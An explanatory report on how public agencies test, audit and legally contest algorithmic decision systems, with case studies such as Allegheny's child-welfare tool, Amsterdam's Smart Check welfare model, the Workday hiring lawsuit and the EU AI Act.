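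Staff did not follow the tool blindly, or they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported their suspicions. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, but to only 15% of the others.

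Staff were less successful when the tool overstated the risk. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could cancel only with a supervisor's approval. They went ahead with 66% of all mandatory investigations, and with 57% of those the fault had wrongly triggered. They showed some ability to recognise these false alarms, but still investigated most of the families involved. The need for approval may partly explain this, though staff may also have had good grounds for investigating some of these families.

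The study treats the tool's intended score as correct, although that score could also be wrong about a child. Most of the errors were also small. The study is still strong evidence because it records what trained staff decided about real families when they did not know that anyone would test them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the staff did well. The staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool misread them. They had time to read the records and had made such decisions before the tool existed. They were also allowed to disagree with the tool, though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. By contrast, Cigna's doctors had no time to use the files. The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities could see that some of the reasons for cancelling grants were baseless, but DOGE overruled him.

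The police cases show that these advantages are not always enough. Detectives had the authority to drop a suspect, and in the Maryland case well over a year passed between the crimes and the arrest. But they had to look for the evidence that would have cleared Williams, and they already had a name and a face that seemed to fit. A department could address this by not requesting a warrant until an officer has recorded where the suspect was at the time of the crime, or explained why nobody can find out.

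Even good reviewers may correct individual cases without discovering that the system is faulty. Allegheny's staff overrode many wrong scores, but the tool gave them only a number, so they could not see that it was misreading the records. If the county had compared their overrides with the underlying data each month, it might have found the fault sooner.

### Sorting files before anyone reads them

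Canada's immigration department uses software that sorts overseas visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the official documents about it in *Is This Not Enough?*. An officer still checks whether there are other reasons to keep eligible applicants out, such as security concerns. Only officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the software's rules or its analysis of the file.

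This design avoids some of the problems at Cigna because officers never see a recommendation they could defer to, and the software can't refuse anyone. A similar approach would suit veterans' disability claims. The department's own assessment rated the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

But the software still influences who gets refused, because it determines which applicants' eligibility an officer will judge. Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants who all deserve a visa. The software marks 80 of the first group as eligible but only 40 of the second, perhaps because similar past applicants had more complicated files. Officers judge the rest and wrongly refuse 10% of them, which is two people in the first group and six in the second.

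| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible by software | 80 | 40 |
| Judged by an officer | 20 | 60 |
| Wrongly refused | 2 | 6 |

The second group suffers three times as many wrongful refusals, although officers made every refusal themselves and treated both groups alike. A review of their decisions would find no bias. The officers could not correct the imbalance either, because they do not know how the software sorted the files.

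There is no direct evidence that this has happened in Canada. Das and colleagues also studied applicants' posts on Reddit, but refused applicants can't tell how the software sorted their files. One post described someone who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and had C$1,500 to cover it. The refusal letter said his finances were insufficient. The cause might have been the sorting, an officer's poor judgement or something missing from the application.

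Officers have also used a separate tool, Chinook, which condenses applications so they can work faster. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Immigration lawyers have complained that some officers relied on the condensed information instead of the full application and issued refusals with generic reasons.

The department could test the sorting by mixing a random sample of applications the software had found eligible into officers' ordinary files. If officers refused many of them, either the software would be approving ineligible people or officers would be wrongly refusing similar applicants in their ordinary files.

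## How can a system be tested before it is used on people?

The test suggested for Canada's visa software would find errors only after the software had sorted thousands of real applicants. An agency can find many faults earlier, some before it has bought or built anything.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, ask three questions in order. Does the system predict what people think it predicts? If so, is it consistent with the values of those it affects, such as fairness? And will both remain true as conditions change? The order matters because a model can predict arrests fairly and still be a poor guide to crime. They also criticise checklists of steps to complete before release, because such a list presupposes that the system will be released.

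An agency could turn this approach into five checks:

1. Is the task possible at all?
2. Does the recorded outcome mean what the decision needs?
3. Does the system work on the people it will judge?
4. What does each kind of error cost, and who pays?
5. Does the system beat present practice in a trial?

The first two checks take little more than a few meetings, while the last needs live cases and months of work. An agency that runs them in this order can drop a hopeless project before starting the months of work.

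### A possible task and the right target

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems built to do what Raji and colleagues call impossible tasks. Common examples claim to detect criminality, sexuality or emotion from a face. They fail for different reasons. Criminality is not a personal trait in the way height is. Sexuality is real, but there is no sound way to infer it from facial features. Emotion recognition relies on a theory that everyone shows a given feeling in the same way, which later research has repeatedly contradicted.

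Sharma accepts that people dispute these classifications. Including predictive policing on the list seems too harsh, because the software tested in Los Angeles predicted more crime than police analysts did. A weak forecast may still be useful and should still go through the later checks.

To apply the first check, a buyer can ask which of the system's inputs could reveal the answer, and how. An input can be useful without directly causing the outcome. Coston and colleagues give the example of race, which helped predict deaths from Covid-19, plausibly in part because it affects access to health care. They also warn that this check can only rule systems out, since a plausible explanation doesn't show that a system works. Michigan's MiDAS would have failed the check, because wage records cannot reveal whether someone lied.

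For the second check, Coston and colleagues suggest imagining an oracle that could answer any question about the future. Staff at a child welfare hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then compares that question with the outcomes in its records. The records may show whether someone reported the family again, but people report poor families and families of colour more readily, whatever the danger to the child. They may also show whether officials removed the child from home, but only for families the agency investigated.

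Other records can show how serious the mismatch is. Researchers found that children with higher scores for risk of removal on the Allegheny tool were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury. This is evidence that the score reflects danger as well as officials' habits, though it is weaker evidence where neglect leaves no injury.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted software to find fraudulent welfare claims, but it counted any inaccuracy in a claim as fraud. Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that this grouped people who lied with people who made honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the software's error rates varied systematically with age and disability, among other traits.

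Coston proposes a statistical test for whether a model is really predicting something it should not. The tester chooses one or more legitimate outcomes, such as students' grades, and a forbidden one, such as their race. The tester then adjusts the model's scores to fit each outcome, so that different base rates do not distort the comparison, and measures the average error for each. The model passes only if its error is clearly larger for the forbidden outcome than for every legitimate one. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing does not prove that the model is predicting the forbidden outcome, because the test can miss a real difference in error, but it is a good reason to re-examine the model's target before release.

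Passing the test does not show that a system is fair either. The hospital software that predicted cost made Black patients look healthier than they were, but it might well have passed by predicting illness better than it predicted race.

### Testing on the right people

Developers usually test a model on cases that an institution has already selected. Coston and colleagues cite research on New York police stops that found a model's error rates were equal across groups among people the police had stopped, but unequal among all the city's residents. In consumer lending, gaps between groups looked smaller among approved borrowers than they were among all applicants.

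An agency can reduce this problem by running the software on its own incoming cases while staff decide as usual without seeing the output. The agency later compares the output with the staff's decisions. It also has to investigate a random sample of the cases that neither staff nor software flagged, or it will learn about false alarms but not misses.

### Who pays for the errors?

Any threshold for action implies a view of how bad each kind of error is. Suppose failing to flag someone who reoffends is *r* times as bad as flagging someone who would not have. Flagging a person with probability *q* of reoffending is then worthwhile only if *q* × *r* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/(1 + *r*). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of *r* from 2.6 to over 15. The threshold would be about 28% at the low end and 6% at the high end, so a court could justify treating far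 more people as dangerous by choosing a higher estimate. A false alarm harms the defendant and a miss harms the public, so each side has a reason to prefer a different estimate.

The errors may also fall unequally on different groups. An earlier example showed that a score can mean the same thing for two groups and still produce different false positive rates. Chouldechova gives the general formula:

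FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags.
- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that has the trait.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the trait.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 100 people.

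| | Higher base rate | Lower base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60% of flags are correct and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders. But the group with more reoffenders has more correct flags, and therefore more wrong ones. It also has fewer people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is higher. Equalising the false positive rates would mean accepting less reliable flags for one group or missing more of its reoffenders.

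In the Florida data on COMPAS, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, those base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as high. The ratio could exceed 1.6 because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

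The formula does not show that such a gap is fair. Its base rate, *p*, comes from the records, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, *p* will be too high for that group.

### A trial against present practice

Accurate predictions may not improve decisions, so Liu and colleagues recommend randomised trials that measure both decisions and outcomes. An agency could assign some offices to use the new system, some to continue as before, and some to use a simple points formula, to see whether the new system's complexity is justified. Assigning whole offices is better than assigning individual cases, because a caseworker who sees scores for some applicants may start to judge the others differently.

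For a benefits office, those outcomes should include late payments to honest applicants as well as detected fraud.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few agencies have prepared as carefully as Amsterdam did for Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by three newsrooms, describes how the city tried to avoid repeating the childcare benefits scandal. Amsterdam's caseworkers check every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people while catching more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

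The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. It used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city consulted academics, its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, officials assessed its effects on privacy and human rights and trained staff to resist automation bias. A flag could not lead directly to a refusal, because one employee had to confirm it, another had to investigate and a third made the decision.

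The Participation Council, a committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the project. Its criticism persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end. It argued that scoring everyone was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had used subjective judgement in labelling cases as worth investigating. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applications. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half the training cases deserved investigation,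 but only 7% of ordinary applications did and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9% chance that an application deserved investigation.

In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports shows the first version's results on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
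| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

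To correct this, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and did the reverse among the others. The gap by nationality nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, without anyone noticing.

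Internal tests suggested that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's register entry called it fairer and more effective than staff before the live pilot had tested either claim.

The pilot ran in mid-2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, although some of the team wanted another year to improve the model.

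Lighthouse Reports could not explain the reversed bias, though it notes that a higher threshold would have reduced the excess flags. Chance may have played a part in the reversal. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, luck could easily account for the gap of about 22%. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the relative gap would be the same, but luck would be an unlikely explanation. The city also had trouble comparing the model with its staff. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, although the joint investigation describes a person reviewing the same applications. The city could have made a clear comparison by randomly assigning some applications to the old process.

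Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the case as a failure of a system that followed all the advice on responsible AI. Following the advice helped the city discover the fault and stop within months, whereas Australia ignored warnings about Robodebt for years. But a consultation or an impact assessment cannot make inconsistent labels more informative. The bias tests also did not address the Participation Council's objection, which would have applied even to an unbiased model.

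Stopping did not make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision." The city was still right to stop, since it had no reason to pay for a replacement that was no better, but it should then have corrected the caseworkers' bias. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The project cost roughly €535,000, which could have paid for more staff. De Zwart proposed building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Most people it wrongly identified would lose only the time it takes to read a letter.

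### Five years of decisions in Barcelona

Testing only the software would miss faults in how people use it. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, a public agency that finds candidates for employers. The agency's analysts choose search terms, run them through the commercial platform TalentClue, and pick a shortlist from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

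The process looked fair to women overall, but not in the shortlists for different types of job. Across all jobs, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
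| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |

US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Women did about as well as men in part-time work and in jobs paying under €15,000, which helps explain how the overall figures could hide gaps elsewhere.

The audit could not establish the cause. It had no data on candidates' skills or experience, and a quarter of the records did not give a gender. TalentClue would not reveal how it ranked people, even to the agency. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so or whom the searches left out. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records.

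The results also depended on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded attempt to fix it. Part of the drop came from a halving of overall shortlisting rates, which would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points if women's relative disadvantage had stayed the same. Galdón-Clavell, whose organisation Eticas carries out such audits, argues for continuous monitoring. Eticas might benefit from this, but the evidence supports the recommendation, because an auditor who visited only in 2017 would have given the agency very different advice from one who visited only in 2022.

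### What sellers tell public buyers

Most public agencies buy their software, so they depend on the seller for much of the evidence. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed FactSheets and draws on interviews with 19 vendors and public officials.

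Vendors were best at describing what their products were for. Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can learn little from this without knowing what the test contained. Twenty-two FactSheets received the lowest score for disclosing training data. One stated only that the developers had used "tens of thousands of images".

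The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors see them partly as advertising. Vendors also worry about lawsuits and about revealing too much to competitors. Some officials mainly wanted to know what problem the product would solve, and were not looking for technical detail. Many of the products were chatbots or office tools rather than systems that decide people's cases, so the study does not show how much sellers of risk scores disclose. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms can still help start a conversation.

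An agency buying a consequential system needs more than a conversation about it. The agency could make payment depend on a test that it runs on its own past cases, with outcomes the vendor has not seen. The vendor would not have to reveal its code, and the agency would get a result it can interpret. A small town may lack the staff or data to do this, but several towns could share the cost of an independent tester, as long as each one checked that the test cases resembled its own.

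### What a test before release cannot show

A system can pass every test and then become less accurate as the cases change. Coston and colleagues imagine a state that starts requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected child abuse. The state's hotline would receive many reports that nobody would have made before, and a model trained on older reports might misjudge them. Agencies can plan for sudden changes like this by retesting the system whenever a law or form changes. A slow change in who applies is harder to notice without regular measurements.

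Officials may also find a new use for a score. US federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to help reduce reoffending by people under supervision, so a high score can bring someone extra help. If a judge used the same score to lengthen sentences, it would be just as accurate, but each false positive would keep someone in prison longer. The new use would therefore need its own test.

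Appeals don't uncover mistakes affecting people who never dispute a refusal. An agency can look for these mistakes by rechecking a random sample of refusals. But if it rechecks 300 and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 people wrongly turned away in 100,000 refusals. The sample would also leave out anyone the software had kept from getting a decision at all, like the candidates in Barcelona who never appeared in an analyst's search.

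## What have courts and regulators done?

When nobody tests a system properly, the people it harms have to rely on the law. Lawsuits and fines have produced some clear wins, usually years after the harm began. Most of the rules that would force an agency or company to check a system before using it have not yet taken effect.

### Limits on decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant one. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions, which apply when a contract requires the automated decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Under the first two,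 the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Because a parliament can authorise automation, Article 22 constrains a bank more than a welfare agency whose government is determined to automate.

A company can't escape the rule by having someone approve everything the software produces. European regulators' guidelines require human involvement that is "not a token review", and Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim would surely have failed that test. The rule was less clear about cases where one company computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. If that were right, SCHUFA would have made no decision when someone was refused a loan, even though it knew how the score worked and the lender might not.

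The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court did not specify what percentage of decisions must follow the score. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score largely determines the outcome, but this is less clear if staff read the files and approve 40 of them. An applicant would need the bank's records to know which was the case. A second ruling, in February 2025, helps a little by requiring companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. A company that wants to keep part of it secret must make its case to a regulator or court.

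In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings. The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary the European Data Protection Board posted in October, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

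Uber disputes much of this. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its fraud suspensions were usually brief and it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes the fraud suspensions, and the fine was not meant to match the drivers' losses. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts this fine at about 1.85%.

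A penalty of that size may well make other companies more careful, but the drivers receive none of it. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator, dates the original complaint, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, to 2020. Uber may end up paying much less than the announced penalty, since PPC Land cites an analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026.

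Some governments are loosening these limits. Since February 2026, organisations in the UK may automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automation is allowed. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents didn't know that current rules let them ask for a human to intervene.

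### Privacy and fair procedure

The Dutch government also lost a case over a system that only chose whom to investigate. System Risk Indication (SyRI) let agencies combine records on residents' work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, and used a risk model to flag possible fraud. Agencies aimed it at poorer neighbourhoods. Civil-rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

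The judges accepted that a government may use new technology against fraud. But the state would not disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators, and it did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. As a result, neither the residents nor the court could check whether the model discriminated or whether so much data was necessary. The court did not need to decide whether a flag counted as an automated decision under Article 22. The government did not appeal. The ruling did not directly help the parents in the childcare benefits scandal, whom the tax authority had selected with a different model.

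In the United States, people have challenged secret calculations as violations of their constitutional right to due process. Idaho cut many disabled people's care budgets in 2011 and refused to reveal the formula, which it called a trade secret. This was the Excel formula in Richardson's survey of decision systems. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge first blocked cuts because the state's notices did not explain them. The lawsuit also forced the state to hand over the formula. The state had thrown away about two thirds of the records it collected to build the formula because they were incomplete or wrong. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to decide people's budgets and violated due process.

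Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then switched to software that sorted people into groups based on their answers to a questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the case exposed errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. A state judge struck down the new rules in 2018 because the state had adopted them without proper public notice.

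These rulings were victories for the plaintiffs, but the Arkansas ruling was about notice, so the state could comply by giving better notice. The judge did not bar the state from using software to set care hours or require the software to be accurate. The Idaho ruling went further because the judge examined the formula itself. In both states, the errors came to light only after people sued. DOGE's use of ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants later came to light the same way.

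### Discrimination law

US law forbids employers from rejecting people because of traits such as race or age. It can also forbid a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough reason, which lawyers call disparate impact. Plaintiffs in these cases don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. That helps when the case is about software, because a developer may not know that a score disadvantages older applicants.

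Cases are easiest when a simple test can expose a crude rule. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant resubmitted the application with a later date of birth, and the company offered an interview. The federal agency that enforces job discrimination law sued, and iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023.

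The lawsuit against Workday is a much harder case. Workday sells recruitment software to over 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software and getting none. Some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs allege that the tools learn from employers' existing workforces and so repeat their biases. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate ...* (2026) that the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue.

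Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications and employers decide whom to hire. In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The theory matters beyond Workday because without it, applicants would have to sue hundreds of employers that use the same software. In May 2025 she allowed people over 40 to join a single age claim, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard at that stage is low. More than 15,000 people joined.

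The case expanded again in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin let applicants from outside California sue under that state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let a claim proceed that the software treats employment gaps as a proxy for disability, but dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

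Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from November 10, 2026, in which Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the age claim from proceeding as a group case and to refuse the plaintiffs permission to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 applicants, because each employer chooses whether to switch them on. It adds that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

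Asking for evidence that the software scored someone is reasonable, but the comparison between employers is much less convincing. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers made about 27 million offers in 2024 from 356 million applications through Workday, or roughly one for every 13. At that rate, nearly every applicant would have rejections from both sorts of employer, whether or not the software discriminates. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at each sort of employer. But Workday says that the data it has produced contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

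Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. If she rules that the age claim cannot proceed as a group case, each of the 15,000 people would have to sue alone, and few people would pay a lawyer for years over one job application. After almost four years, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### Does access to evidence decide the outcome?

A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software was involved, let alone whether it was wrong. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that laws put too much weight on explaining decisions and too little on letting people check them. Someone who learns that a lender refused them for having too much debt still can't tell whether the lender added up the debt correctly.

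Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the claimants obtained evidence about how the system behaved. A case counted as a win if it led to a judgment or court order in the claimants' favour, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 |
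| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Claimants won 93% of the finished cases in which they had access and 9% of those in which they did not. Explanations seemed to make little difference. Claimants with access won about equally often however well the organisation had explained itself, and all four who got a detailed explanation but no access lost.

The sample can't show that access caused the gap, even though the gap looks enormous. Stewart took many of the cases from regulators' published settlements and findings. Nearly all of these are wins, and regulators can usually demand records. Lawyers also tend to turn down cases they can't prove, while defendants may settle once damaging documents come out. In addition, one person classified every case and, when in doubt, counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more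 likely to be able to do that.

The comparison also rests on very few finished cases without access to the evidence, with 11 in the main table and 13 in another. If claimants won all 17 unresolved cases without access and lost all 31 with it, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on cases that are still open. A claimant who obtains the evidence next year would also move from the row without access to the row with it.

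Stewart acknowledges the selection effects and presents the result as a diagnosis, not proof of a cause. The result does support the modest conclusion that people who successfully challenge an algorithm in court have nearly always found out something about how it behaves. It doesn't show how many of those who lost would have won with the same evidence. The Idaho and Arkansas cases are better evidence that access matters, because the records there revealed specific mistakes.

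The paper proposes letting people test a system without suing. In its example, an employer's software gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71, so the employer has to justify the difference. Much the same test exposed iTutorGroup. Companies would not have to publish their code, but a dishonest one could make the test version behave better than the real one, so regulators would have to compare the two.

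### Rules before use

The EU's AI Act requires checks before anyone suffers harm. It classes AI as high-risk in eight areas, which include hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, test accuracy and allow human oversight. Public bodies will have to assess the effect on people's rights before using such a system. Amsterdam did most of this voluntarily for Smart Check.

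These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, without changing what they require (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI built into regulated products, they start in August 2028. Some of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including those on using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime and on reading employees' emotions, except for medical or safety purposes.

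The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover the averaging in Robodebt and MiDAS, which were among the most damaging systems. Article 22 of the GDPR is better designed here because it depends on how a decision affects someone, however simple the software is.

The United States has no comparable federal law, and the states have moved at different speeds. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect. California's rules on automated decisions start to apply in January 2027. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims. This rule is useful because it stops employers from blaming the software, as government lawyers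 tried to do in the humanities grants case, without requiring new inspectors.

A rule can do little without enforcement, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows. Since 2023, the law has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of these tools and publish a summary, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. City officials checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

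Australia's reforms after Robodebt have been gradual. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor them, and the government began consulting on the framework in late 2024. From December 10, 2026, a separate privacy reform requires agencies and many businesses to disclose what kinds of decisions they leave largely to computer programs. A new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, may do more to prevent a repeat. It has a panel for cases that raise wider problems, and it must publish decisions with significant implications for government policy. The old tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings against income averaging, which made them easier to ignore.

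### Do these rules slow useful automation?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" by postponing the duties. Such rules can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Suppose an automated system really could decide 30% of the US Department of Veterans Affairs' 2 million yearly disability claims in 30 days instead of 130. Delaying that system for a year would make 600,000 veterans wait about 100 days longer.

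The direct cost of complying looks more manageable. The European Commission estimates it at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). The higher figure is about 8% of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. Robodebt's net cost of A$565 million, or roughly €300 million, would pay for checks on more than 7,000 systems. This comparison leaves out delays and good projects that agencies abandon, and it assumes that the checks would work, which nobody can know until the duties apply. Robodebt's officials had legal advice against averaging before they started, and they might have ignored a required assessment too.

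But without checks in advance, people have to wait for courts and regulators, and that has usually taken years.

| System | Began | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho care budgets | 2011 | Formula ruled unlawful, 2016 | 5 |
| MiDAS | 2013 | $20 million settlement, 2022 | 9 |
| SyRI | 2014 | Legislation struck down, 2020 | 6 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | First settlement, 2021 | 6 |
| Arkansas care hours | 2016 | Rules struck down, 2018 | 2 |
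| Uber deactivations | 2018 | Fine under appeal, 2026 | 8 |
| Humanities grants | 2025 | Ruled unlawful and under appeal, 2026 | 1 |

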